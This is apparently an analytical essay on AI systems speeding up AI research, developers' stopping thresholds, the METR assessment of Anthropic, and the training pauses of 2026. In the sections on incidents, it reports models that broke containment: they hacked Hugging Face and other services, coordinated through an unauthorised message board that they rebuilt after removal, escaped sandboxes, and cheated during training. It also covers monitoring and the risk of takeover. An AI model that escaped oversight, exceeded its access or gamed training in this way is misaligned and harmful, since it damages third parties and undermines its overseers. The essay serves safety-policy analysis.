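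During a training run, a developer will mostly have to use automated tests. It could repeat human trials with its recent models to learn roughly how test scores relate to what people can do in a laboratory with a model's help. If people helped by a model that scored 0.58 still mostly fail, the same score at a checkpoint is less alarming. If a checkpoint scored well above every model in the trials, the developer would have to secure the weights and decide about further training before it knew what the model could do.

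## AI that does AI research as a stopping point

Slow tests become a bigger problem if AI progress speeds up. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how the company hands a growing share of its research to Claude. If this went far enough, it would lead to recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs and builds its own successor without people. Anthropic says it has not reached that point and may never do so, but that recursive self-improvement could come sooner than most institutions are ready for.

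Many people treat automated AI research as the most important threshold because it affects all the others. Each better model helps build the next one sooner, which leaves less time to find out what the current one can do. *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*, a METR pilot study, notes that some economic models predict many years of progress in a few months. A developer that needs six months to secure its weights may have enough warning at today's pace of progress but far too little at five times that pace.

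### When the loop speeds up

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, uses a simple model of this loop. A model's ability depends on training compute and on how efficiently the developer uses it. Researchers improve the efficiency, and for that they need both labour, which AI can multiply, and computer time for experiments. Cotra assumes that the two matter about equally, so research speed grows with the square root of their product. Each improvement also makes the next one harder to find. The time needed to double efficiency then changes as follows:

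next doubling time = last doubling time × extra difficulty / √(labour growth × compute growth)

Suppose the last doubling took six months and the next needs 1.5 times as much research. If better models let researchers work four times as fast, and compute for experiments stays the same, the next doubling takes:

6 × 1.5 / √(4 × 1) = 4.5 months

If the same thing happens again, the next two doublings after that take 3.4 and 2.5 months. But if the better models only make researchers twice as fast, the next doubling takes about 6.4 months, so progress slows even though AI is helping. Doubling the compute for experiments as well would bring it back to 4.5 months. With these invented numbers, progress accelerates only when the growth factors for labour and compute multiply to more than 1.5², or 2.25.

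Taken literally, the first case would fit any number of doublings into two years. That can't happen, because some steps don't get faster, and they limit how fast the whole process can go. Engineers call this Amdahl's law. If experiments take up 20% of a project's time and AI can't shorten them, the project can never go more than five times as fast, however quickly AI does the rest. Anthropic already has a version of this problem, because Claude now writes code faster than people can review it.

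### Three companies' thresholds

Anthropic's July 2026 policy sets a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". As Cotra paraphrases it, a model crosses the threshold when Anthropic observes or expects overall progress at twice the fastest rate the company sustained before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. The table compares this threshold with those in OpenAI's April 2025 framework and Google DeepMind's 2025 framework.

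| Threshold | What has to happen | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Overall progress doubles, plausibly because of AI | The fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much |
| OpenAI, High | The model helps every researcher as much as a very good mid-career engineer would | OpenAI's researchers in 2024 |
| OpenAI, Critical | An AI agent outdoes human research scientists, or a generation of progress takes a fifth of the time for several months | Progress in 2024 |
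| Google DeepMind, acceleration | The use of AI substantially speeds up AI progress | Historical rates |
| Google DeepMind, automation | The model can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI algorithms, at about the same cost | Human teams |

Anthropic's threshold should come well before OpenAI's Critical level, since a company would reach double speed before five times. The speed part of OpenAI's test also gives a late warning. If "several months" means three, a company moving at five times the 2024 pace would make 15 months' worth of 2024 progress before meeting it. The other part of the test, an agent that outdoes human scientists, could give an earlier signal, but testers would have to agree on what counts as outdoing them. Google DeepMind puts no number on "substantially", so outsiders can't tell when to expect its first threshold.

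A threshold based on speed also covers a whole company over many months, so it can't show which training run is dangerous. Crossing it doesn't oblige Anthropic to stop, because the company's two promises to delay training depend partly on what its competitors do.

### What Anthropic measures

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, introduced three measures of how much of the company's AI research AI performs, how well the company oversees its agents, and how it divides its compute. 林 (2026) gives the values in a Taiwanese news report, *Anthropic公開AI發展測量工具 揭自動化、算力與代理監管*.

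The first measure sorts research tasks into levels from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works entirely on its own. In August 2026 no task had reached AL5. Claude led 26% of the work, completing most of each task from a high-level instruction while people supervised. More than 90% was at least collaborative, the level at which Claude does a lot of the work under close guidance.

These shares are rough. One Claude agent lists tasks from employees' work records, and another rates them against criteria set by Epoch AI. Its ratings matched human ratings only 59% of the time. If the errors are similar from month to month, the measure can still show a trend, but a limit such as "stop when Claude leads half the work" would depend heavily on the rater.

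The second measure covers about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering at Anthropic. An automated monitor checks every action before an agent takes it, and another reviews the records afterwards. The first monitor blocked over 21,000 of more than a billion decisions, or about one in 47,000. The second monitor flags one or two records per thousand, and people review about 50 high-priority cases a week. A low rate of blocked actions could mean that the agents behave well or that the first monitor misses harmful actions. Anthropic could distinguish the two by planting harmful actions and counting how many the monitor catches.

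For the third measure, Anthropic examined one week in July. Safety work took about 6% of the compute Anthropic used for AI research and 12% of the compute for research that AI carried out. Anthropic counted only work whose main purpose was to make AI safer, more robust or easier to understand. It expects all these figures to change if companies agree to slow down, so the figures could help outsiders check whether a company has kept such an agreement.

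Anthropic's threshold depends on the speed of progress, which none of the measures gives. Claude could lead most of the work and still speed it up only a little if experiments were the bottleneck.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR tried to measure the speed directly. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on test scores, compute, staffing and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

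The main public evidence of faster progress is AECI, Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capabilities index. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR's overall estimate that progress had roughly doubled applies only to well-specified tasks. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration.

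Outsiders could not have found this from released models alone. Mowshowitz points out that the public models' results are also consistent with a single jump in ability when Mythos appeared, with no lasting change in the rate of progress. The case for a faster trend depends partly on scores from unreleased models, and nobody outside the company can rerun those tests.

The estimate also depends on how METR analysed the scores. Other reasonable choices gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports two explanations that METR offered for the lower figure: Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' are.

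The evidence that Anthropic redacted includes METR's reasons for thinking AI is the main cause, according to Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the full text. Mowshowitz adds that it includes the analysis of bottlenecks. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found nothing obvious that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Readers have to take this conclusion on trust, although it matters most for what happens next. METR says that much of what Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations, so even the full evidence would not have settled everything.

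Cotra argues that if overall progress is twice as fast, AI must be speeding up researchers by far more than two times. By Ho and colleagues' figures, better methods account for a little over half of progress, and growth in training compute accounts for the rest. If compute grows at its old rate, methods have to improve about 2.8 times as fast to double the total. Under the square-root rule, that takes about eight times as much labour, and more as ideas get harder to find. Cotra estimates roughly ten times, with a lot of uncertainty. Anthropic's staff informally report about twelve.

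That agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because people are poor judges of how much AI helps them. In a March 2026 poll of 130 Anthropic researchers, the median answer was that Mythos Preview let them produce about four times as much. Anthropic expected the true figure to be somewhat lower. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* criticizes Anthropic for publishing almost nothing about how it ran the poll or how much it trusted the result. LessWrong user wunan disbelieves such reports, citing a METR study in which people overestimated how much AI helped them.

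### Has Anthropic crossed its own threshold?

The answer depends on small differences around a twofold speedup. In its public August Risk Report, Anthropic said that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that Anthropic was less sure in the private version. Its central estimate there was just below two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it added that the overall speedup could plausibly be above two. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a speedup of 1.97.

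METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models of July 15 was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. In early November, Anthropic wrote in its S-1, the document a company files before selling shares to the public, that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra thinks Anthropic has already met that threshold.

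People can disagree about whether Anthropic has crossed the threshold because it specifies both a speed and a cause. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) estimates from METR's figures that AI alone has made progress 1.7 times as fast. Anthropic is therefore still below the threshold if AI must account for the whole doubling, but has probably crossed it if AI need only have plausibly played the main part, which is how Cotra reads it.

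This is a poor design for a stopping point because a company can stay below the threshold by choosing one defensible estimate over another. METR (2026) had already raised a related problem in May, when it reviewed Anthropic's February Risk Report and found that the company's argument overlooked the possibility of a large speed-up before AI could do all the research.

### AI assistance or reinforcement learning

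A company's progress can speed up for reasons other than AI helping its researchers. The blogger nostalgebraist has argued that the cause may be large-scale reinforcement learning, which companies adopted at different times. A company that scaled it up late would show a late acceleration, even if its researchers worked no faster. This could also explain why METR's estimate drops from 1.9 to 1.4 when it includes other developers, because some of them would have sped up earlier.

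Reinforcement learning has changed the trend before. Epoch AI found that models trained to reason at length made a one-off jump in ability and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. The forum commenter Popst argues that the fast rate will be temporary because companies are scaling up expensive new methods from a very low starting point. Popst adds that progress on Epoch AI's index sped up at least 18 months before AI was much help to researchers.

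That earlier speed-up shows that other causes can steepen the curve, but it can't explain METR's result by itself. METR's baseline begins in March 2024, about when the earlier speed-up started, so the new rate is twice that of a period that already included reasoning models. A second burst of reinforcement learning at Anthropic could still explain the result.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. This rules out the simplest alternative but doesn't fully answer nostalgebraist, because a company can move compute from pretraining to reinforcement learning without using more in total. METR saw how much compute went to each kind of training, so it may have had good grounds to reject such a shift as the cause too, but the public can't check whether it did.

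METR thinks causes other than AI probably influenced the acceleration in late 2025. dprkay (2026) notes in *dprkay's Shortform* that two of the eleven researchers METR quotes mentioned hiring, and one of them called it the biggest factor. Another favoured a non-AI cause that Anthropic redacted. dprkay also redrew METR's graph and found that it fits a jump when Mythos arrived, followed by progress at about 1.6 times the earlier rate. The jump may have had a cause that will not recur, such as Mythos's size, in which case a straight line through all the scores exaggerates the lasting change.

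Some data could separate the explanations:

- Compute for each stage of training, model by model and for several companies. If each company's progress speeds up when its reinforcement learning does, and not when its staff get better AI agents, nostalgebraist is probably right.
- Pretraining loss plotted against compute, which Raschka also wanted to see. Reinforcement learning doesn't change pretraining loss, so a fall steeper than compute predicts would need another explanation.
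- Trials in which a company randomly assigns research projects to teams with and without its newest model. These would measure the effect of AI most directly. However, the results would be biased if the keenest users refused to work without it.

Time will also help show whether reinforcement learning or AI assistance caused the speed-up. dprkay thinks reinforcement learning already takes so much of training compute that its share may be impossible to double again. If that growing share caused the speed-up, progress should slow once companies have no more compute to shift to it. If AI assistance is the cause, progress should stay fast or accelerate with each new model. Waiting is risky, because a developer that needs a year of data to be sure would have built several more generations of models by then.

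### Is full self-improvement close?

METR's assessment changed many forecasts. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive model from Lifland and colleagues had given under a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by 1.7 times in November 2026. They now all expect a superhuman AI researcher during 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down. They define this as roughly the point where a company would rather lose all its human researchers than all its AI. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano thinks an AI takeover is possible within six to twelve months and has called for a pause.

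Lifland and colleagues' methods give dates from February 2027 to mid-2028. The agreement is weaker than it looks because several of the methods start from METR's estimate, and others use Anthropic's automation levels or its employees' reports. If the speed-up turns out to be temporary, many of the forecasts will be wrong together.

One reason for doubt is that people, in Anthropic's view, still have an advantage in research taste, which means choosing problems and knowing which results to trust. Anthropic tested this by asking models what to do next at points where one of its researchers had taken a wrong turn. Mythos Preview's suggestion beat the researcher's choice in 64% of 129 cases, up from 51% for the best model five months earlier. But in another 127 cases, where the researcher's next step was already strong, the models' suggestions beat it only about 20% of the time. A Claude model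 judged both tests.

AI agents have done much better when someone else sets the goal. Anthropic gave a group of agents the open AI safety problem of whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two people closed 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible results in about a week. The agents closed 97%, using 800 hours of combined running time and about $18,000 of compute. But people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the result didn't transfer cleanly to full-size models.

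Anthropic describes a future in which progress stalls because AI's research taste doesn't improve with scale, or because chips and electricity run short. It considers this unlikely, and argues that AI rarely advances through great insights and that most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which Claude already does well. This is a good argument for expecting AI to speed up research a lot, but a weaker one for expecting it to replace people altogether. Under Amdahl's law, as the other steps got faster, choosing the direction of research would become the slow step.

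Cost could also slow things down. dprkay reads OpenAI's figures as showing that researchers at the 90th percentile of usage each used about $7,500 worth of AI a day by mid-August, double the amount five weeks earlier. Even if OpenAI pays only a tenth of that price, dprkay doubts it could afford more than a few more doublings. Cheaper models would postpone the limit by perhaps a few months.

Even with people still in charge, a lasting doubling of research speed would halve the time available for safety tests. A stopping rule therefore doesn't have to settle whether full self-improvement will arrive in 2027 or much later.

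### A wait before the new model joins the research

Amodei proposes a law to slow the loop in which AI models help build their successors. A developer would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. This is less drastic than a ban on training, because the developer could keep working with its older models in the meantime.

Anthropic has adopted a shorter version. Häggström's *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026) quotes its promise that, for 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier of capabilities, the company won't use that model for research to make future models more capable. Amodei calls such steps voluntary first moves towards the law he wants. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) reports that the wait could grow over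 time.

Häggström, a mathematician who wants AI development to stop, finds a 14-day wait absurdly short. If six more generations of Claude separate the start of self-improvement from extremely powerful AI, which he considers an optimistic assumption, the waits would add up to 84 days.

The real delay would be shorter still, because research continues with the older model:

delay = wait × (1 − 1 / speed-up from the new model)

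If the new model would make research 1.2 times as fast as the old one, a 14-day wait delays progress by about 2.3 days and a 90-day wait delays it by 15. If it would double the speed, the delays are 7 and 45 days. Waiting therefore slows progress most when each new model speeds up research a lot, which is when a slowdown is most useful. But even a 90-day wait could not halve the speed of progress unless new models arrived very often.

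The wait may do more good as time for testing. But 14 days is barely enough for one of METR's time horizon evaluations and leaves no time to act on the result. METR's assessment of Anthropic took eleven weeks, which would fit into 90 days but not 60, and a laboratory trial like the one with 153 novices would take longer than 90 days. The law would also need to specify which findings extend the wait. Otherwise, under a 60-day wait, a developer could get a bad result on day 50 and still start using the model on day 61.

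A legal wait also needs a clear trigger, and "much stronger" is too vague. A developer could avoid the wait by releasing several modest upgrades, none much stronger than the last. Comparing each model with the last one that completed a wait would prevent this, but someone would still have to choose the test and the score. Anthropic's own trigger is a model that "advances the frontier", but it's unclear whose frontier counts, since a company may not know what its rivals have built in secret. Anthropic's promised wait also starts after training, which leaves open whether it could use a promising checkpoint for research before the run ends.

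The restricted activity is also hard to define. Fixing a crashed training job and improving the software for running experiments both help build the next model, though neither looks like research into new abilities. Anthropic could classify work by its main purpose, as it did when it counted safety compute, but the same project can make a model both safer and more useful. A commentator in Mowshowitz's *The Pacing of the Frontier* prefers a speed limit to a pause but admits to having no idea how to measure one.

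Willison (2026) quotes a different rule suggested by Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher and educator. The company with the top-ranked model would agree not to use it for frontier AI research, while everyone else could. Howard doesn't want to slow AI down, but says a company that really does should follow this rule. The rule would prevent the leader from using its best model to get further ahead, and it needs no waiting period. It would also give many more people a powerful research tool. Once a rival used that tool to build a better model, the frontier would have moved anyway, and the restriction would pass to the new leader.

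## What has made developers pause or delay training

*OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI paused parts of its AI development over safety for the first time in the summer of 2026, after its models hacked another company. OpenAI paused training again in September, and Anthropic delayed training its next model in November. Thresholds set in advance played only a small part in these decisions.

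### The July incidents and the signs before them

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of several models with some of their safeguards reduced. The models were not supposed to have internet access. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how they gained access, broke into parts of the company's own research systems and into Hugging Face's, and took a limited amount of private data. Forlini reports that they also hacked four other services. One internal research model was responsible for most of the activity.

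OpenAI had seen signs of this for weeks. In May, agents in a training run began leaving messages for each other on an internal system, although OpenAI had not enabled them to communicate. Late that month, an internal team noticed an agent using this message board and saw agents reaching the internet without permission. On July 4, the agents' activity crashed the internal system. OpenAI's security team fixed the problems it found and let the tests resume, but the leaders of the response didn't know that the message board existed. The agents had rebuilt it by July 8 and were inside Hugging Face's systems by July 11. An alert from OpenAI's monitoring led to the discovery on July 19, three days after Hugging Face publicly disclosed an intrusion.

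The observation in late May was a good warning signal in most respects. It came about six weeks before the hack and involved the same behaviour that later caused the damage. It failed because it didn't reach anyone who both understood it and could stop the run.

OpenAI found another possible signal only afterwards, when it searched the records of a training run that contributed to the internal research model. Complex cheating and unauthorised communication had both become more common as training went on, and either trend could have been a reason to pause and investigate. However, OpenAI had used what it learned from the hack to make its monitor better at finding these behaviours, so a monitor designed before the hack might have missed them. At the time, the company also focused its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest and didn't cover every run in which models used tools.

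OpenAI calls the hack a "warning shot". The hack led to a pause when the earlier signs had not, probably because the victim was another company and the intrusion was already public, so nobody could still treat it as a fault in an internal system.

The hack had less immediate effect on Anthropic. In August the company said it didn't need to pause work on its most capable models as long as its safeguards held, and pointed to a 186-page risk report, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. But 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026) reports that Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 cybersecurity test runs that summer and disclosed three in which Claude models had escaped the test environment. Two outside companies were affected, and neither noticed until Anthropic told them. A developer that pauses only after an incident may therefore miss one that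 has already happened. By September, Anthropic had also paused some reinforcement learning.

People can also get used to incidents. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), published the day before the company disclosed its part in the hack, describes another model, trained for long tasks, that had failed in new ways OpenAI's pre-release tests didn't capture. The company paused employees' access, built new tests and monitoring, and then restored limited access. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, praised the pause but wrote that "we have become numb to all this". He thinks people now expect models to be misaligned and respond only when misalignment causes a practical problem for a planned release.

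### OpenAI's stops in August

Immediately after the hack, OpenAI paused research runs in which its frontier models could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It then reviewed them one by one to decide which could safely resume.

On August 7, OpenAI paused any work on Astra that didn't meet its new security controls, because it could not rule out that the model had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. Many Astra runs had still not resumed by August 18. This is the clearest case of a pause that followed from a threshold set in advance. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company's framework required it to slow development. Under that framework, OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject the Safety Advisory Group's recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decision.

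OpenAI also announced that day that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release while it secured its research systems and extended its monitoring. It was delaying its largest planned reinforcement learning run until smaller runs had provided more evidence that its training produced aligned models. It gave no date for starting the large run.

The company said it slowed down because of the hack, the Astra result and rapid progress in its own research, so the written threshold was only part of the cause. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, put more weight on judgement. In a post quoted in SmarterX's *OpenAI Pauses Frontier AI Training*, he wrote that the company had always said it would act "if we felt" that models' capabilities were growing faster than safety work. Mowshowitz also quotes him telling the journalist Alex Heath that unreleased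 models were showing "various degrees of misalignment". The framework sets no threshold for such misalignment, so nobody could have used it to predict when OpenAI would stop on those grounds.

### The pause in September

On September 20, an agent assigned to look up information escaped its sandbox and reached a public chatbot on the internet. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert within 15 minutes, and human reviewers received it three minutes later, according to 北京商报. In July, agents had been back on the internet for 11 days before an alert exposed them. OpenAI had clearly learned from the July hack how to notice an escape sooner, but not how to prevent one.

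OpenAI considered the new incident less serious than the hack but responded more broadly. It stopped all training and evaluation of its most capable models, as well as internal work in which those models used tools. ChatGPT and OpenAI's other public services kept running. The pause became public on September 25, when OpenAI was also disclosing other failures. Le Recul's *OpenAI suspend l'entraînement de ses modèles* (2026) reports that OpenAI's models had accessed four Australian government systems and published 53 images belonging to ChatGPT users.

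*OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reported OpenAI's statement that training would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". Training resumed on October 1 after 11 days, according to *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (Radar Digital, 2026), which means the pause began on the day of the escape. *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (Reuters, 2026) reported the restart on October 23, when OpenAI said that it had tightened security and barred internet access. A rival that paused in solidarity could therefore have kept waiting for three weeks after OpenAI restarted.

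The 30-minute rule that OpenAI had introduced in August would at most have required staff to stop the run with the escaped agent, but the company also stopped similar work and decided never to restart that run. Training had already penalised this kind of escape, so the incident was evidence that the penalty was too weak or that the model had not learned the intended lesson. OpenAI planned to begin a new run with more alignment training.

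OpenAI confirmed the reason for the pause on November 30 in *People must remain in control of the future*, which also proposed limits for the whole industry. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the company wrote it had stopped "at a real competitive cost".

### Anthropic's delay

Amodei announced Anthropic's delay the same day. StanislavKrym quotes him as saying that the company decided to require a higher standard of alignment and security for its next generation of models than it had at the time. It therefore moved the start of pretraining from November to January at the earliest, a delay of at least six weeks. Amodei wrote that no incident, or credible concern that one had occurred, prompted this.

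Anthropic will extend the delay in training its latest AI model if it isn't satisfied with its progress on safety by January, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Yicai's *两大AI巨头同日呼吁放缓AI研发* (2026) adds that the company was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety work and had found and fixed over 18,000 security problems in its internal systems.

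This was the only stop that came before pretraining, when there were no weights to steal, so it was the best timed for preventing theft. OpenAI's pauses all involved models it had already at least partly trained.

The delay is harder to learn from as an example of a warning signal because Amodei's explanation doesn't mention a test score or a threshold in the company's policy. Outsiders don't know what the higher standard is, so in January they won't be able to tell whether Anthropic has met it or relaxed it. Amodei also wrote that the company would stop altogether if it concluded that it couldn't build AI safely. This is a serious promise, but it too depends on the company's judgment, and he doesn't say what evidence would lead to that conclusion.

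### Alarm among employees

Some Anthropic and OpenAI employees are more worried than these announcements suggest. On November 24, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (2026) that many employees at both companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. According to Axios, each company had models far more powerful than its public ones, and internal tests had shown that these stronger models were hard to contain or control. Some employees thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. Employees were also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only.

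OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, and that the company may slow down or hold models back. Neither response gives a level of concern at which the company would stop training.

There are good reasons to take the employees seriously. They can see models that nobody outside has tested, and many would lose money if their company fell behind. They have sometimes spotted problems early, as when an internal team saw the agents' unauthorised activity in May. On September 28, OpenAI held back the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because its own researchers had raised security concerns. According to Beaumont, the company's head of safety systems said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". It had become more persistent at finishing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh this against the risk of unauthorised behaviour.

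Some senior staff have expressed similar concerns openly. Pachocki wrote in September that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring" well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). Named statements like his are easier to assess than anonymous ones because readers know what the speaker has seen and can hold him to his words later.

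The reported alarm is still hard to use as a signal. "Many" could mean a few dozen people or half the company, and those who talk to reporters may be more worried than their colleagues. Employees also disagree. Lotz notes an earlier Axios report that some Anthropic staff expect humanity to hand over authority to superintelligent systems safely, an idea that Amodei rejects. Even those who want a slowdown may not want to stop now. More than 1,100 AI company employees signed a letter about pacing in July, but the policy expert Peter Wildeford told Fortune (2026) that the signatories he had talked to did not want a pause.

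How much the alarm should worry us depends on how often employees are alarmed by models that turn out to be safe. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a new model is dangerous, and that staff would raise the alarm about 80% of dangerous models. If they would also raise it about 40% of safe ones, an alarm increases the chance of danger to only 18%:

(0.1 × 0.8) / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.4) ≈ 18%

If they would raise it for only 5% of safe models, the chance rises to 64%. Nobody has published figures like these. A company could collect them by asking everyone who tests its new models the same questions and comparing the answers with what happens later. Until then, private alarm is a good reason to investigate a model and ask the company for evidence, but it isn't enough on its own to establish that a particular run is too dangerous.

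### Rules, incidents and judgement

The table lists the six best-documented stops. In each case, the company itself decided when to stop and when it had done enough to resume.

| Began in 2026 | What stopped | How long | Stated cause | Condition for going ahead | Threshold fixed in advance? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July | OpenAI's research runs with code execution or internet tools | Varied by run | The Hugging Face hack | A safety review of each run | None cited |
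| August 7 | OpenAI's work on Astra that fell short of new security controls | Some still paused on August 18 | Test results and expert opinion | Meeting the controls | Yes: Critical cyber capability |
| By August 18 | Reinforcement learning on OpenAI's latest models intended for release | Two weeks | The hack, Astra and rapid progress | Safer research systems and wider monitoring | In part |
| By August 18 | OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run | No end date given | The same | More evidence of alignment | In part |
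| September 20 | Training and evaluation of OpenAI's most capable models | 11 days | An agent's escape from its sandbox | Confidence in additional safeguards | None cited |
| November | Pretraining of Anthropic's next model | At least six weeks | A wish for a higher safety standard | Satisfactory progress on safety | None cited |

Incidents alone caused two of the stops, and a written rule caused one. Anthropic's stop was a judgement call, and the other two had mixed causes. Neither company attributed a stop to training compute, pretraining loss or a forecast of a planned model's capabilities. The one threshold that clearly worked was based on tests of an existing model.

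Incidents prompted stops only during reinforcement learning and testing, where models use tools and can do something visibly wrong. A developer that relies on incidents for warning will get none before pretraining, and none about biological weapons until someone has tried to make one. The incidents in 2026 were useful warnings largely because the damage was small enough to recover from.

The type of problem also seems to affect how long a stop lasts. OpenAI resumed training within weeks when the problem was specific security gaps that its engineers could close. It is much harder to say when a company has enough evidence of alignment, and OpenAI gave no end date for the stop that depended on such evidence. Anthropic's delay depends on both security and alignment, so better security alone shouldn't be enough to end it.

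The written rule's one clear advantage over judgement was that it made OpenAI act on an unclear result before anything had gone wrong with Astra. But the September pause shows that a company may also do more than its rules require. Rules are therefore most useful as a minimum when the company's leaders would prefer to continue.

### How much the delays cost

Sceptics suspect that the companies chose to stop when a pause would do little harm to their business. At a staff meeting in September, Altman raised the idea of a joint pause with rivals. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, pointed out that OpenAI was then so short of compute that it had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT plan. Pausing training could free chips for paying customers. Le Recul noted that OpenAI released a new model four days after announcing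 the September pause.

In the comments on StanislavKrym's post, a user called Archimedes asked whether Anthropic's delay was "safety-washing". The company might just have finished pretraining one generation of models and needed its chips for the later stages anyway, in which case pretraining would have paused without any concern about safety. Investors didn't seem to mind the delay. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, although they had been trading for less than two weeks and could have risen for other reasons.

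We can estimate the most that six weeks would cost if a company stood still while its rivals continued. METR found that time horizons were doubling every 3.6 months, so over six weeks (about 1.4 months) they would grow by a factor of:

2^(1.4 / 3.6) ≈ 1.3

After a six-week pause, the rivals' models would be able to do tasks about 30% longer, compared with about 7% longer after an 11-day pause. The six-week loss is substantial if the leading companies are only three months apart, because it is half of that lead. But Anthropic postponed only pretraining and could continue reinforcement learning and research in the meantime, so the real loss is probably smaller.

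Defenders of the delay point to commitments that are harder to explain as publicity. RogerDearnaley, another commenter, noted that Anthropic was also moving a significant number of researchers from improving capabilities to safety. OpenAI's new monitoring uses roughly 20% as much compute as the model activity it covers, and the company has to keep paying for it now that training has resumed. Jacob Young argued that if Anthropic were using the announcement to hide that it was racing ahead, an employee would probably expose it. A user called Afterimage thought Amodei would not give up the company's reputation for such a small gain, though he might if superintelligence were only months away.

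These are reasonable arguments that the delays are real, but they are weaker evidence that either company would stop when it had a lot to lose, such as halfway through a very large run with a rival close behind. Afterimage's exception is the most important case because the danger would be greatest then.

Outsiders can't yet measure what Anthropic gave up. Amodei says the company has begun working with independent evaluators who have access similar to an employee's. They could check what the company did with the chips meant for pretraining between November and January, and whether it wrote down its higher standard before deciding it had met that standard.

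## Developers with different thresholds

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each decided alone when to stop, and other developers were free to carry on. How much a stop reduces the danger depends on what those other developers do.

Some invented numbers show the range. Suppose three developers each plan a run with an independent 2% chance of causing a disaster. The chance of at least one disaster is:

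1 − 0.98³ ≈ 5.9%

If one developer cancels its run and nobody else changes anything, the total risk falls from 5.9% to about 4%. If a second developer also cancels, it falls to 2%. But the two remaining developers might instead see an opportunity to take the lead and cut their safety work short. If that raises the risk of each of their runs to 3%, the total returns to 5.9%, and the developer that canceled has fallen behind without reducing it.

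Companies sometimes follow each other. In September, Amodei promised to give independent evaluators employee-like access to Anthropic, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same (Constantin, 2026, *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*). But a company gives up much less by matching that promise than by cancelling a training run.

### Why rivals cut corners

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model of a race to build the first very powerful AI. Each of n teams has a random capability between 0 and µ and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

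Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. If e is 0, teams don't care which of them wins, and if e is 1, losing to a rival is as bad to them as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues looked for the Nash equilibrium, the set of choices in which no team could do better by changing only its own.

The easiest version to solve is one where nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. All the teams then choose the same s, and each has a 1/n chance of winning. For each small amount of safety a team gives up, its chance of winning rises by 1/µ of that amount, and beating a rival is worth s × e. The cost is extra risk in the 1/n of cases where the team would have won anyway. The two balance when:

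s × e / µ = 1 / n

s = µ / (e × n), up to a maximum of 1

So once competition has started to reduce precautions, doubling the number of teams halves the precautions each team takes. The table gives the chance of disaster when µ is 2, calculated from the paper's formulas. At that value, the range of possible capabilities is twice the advantage a team could gain by dropping all its precautions.

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
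|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
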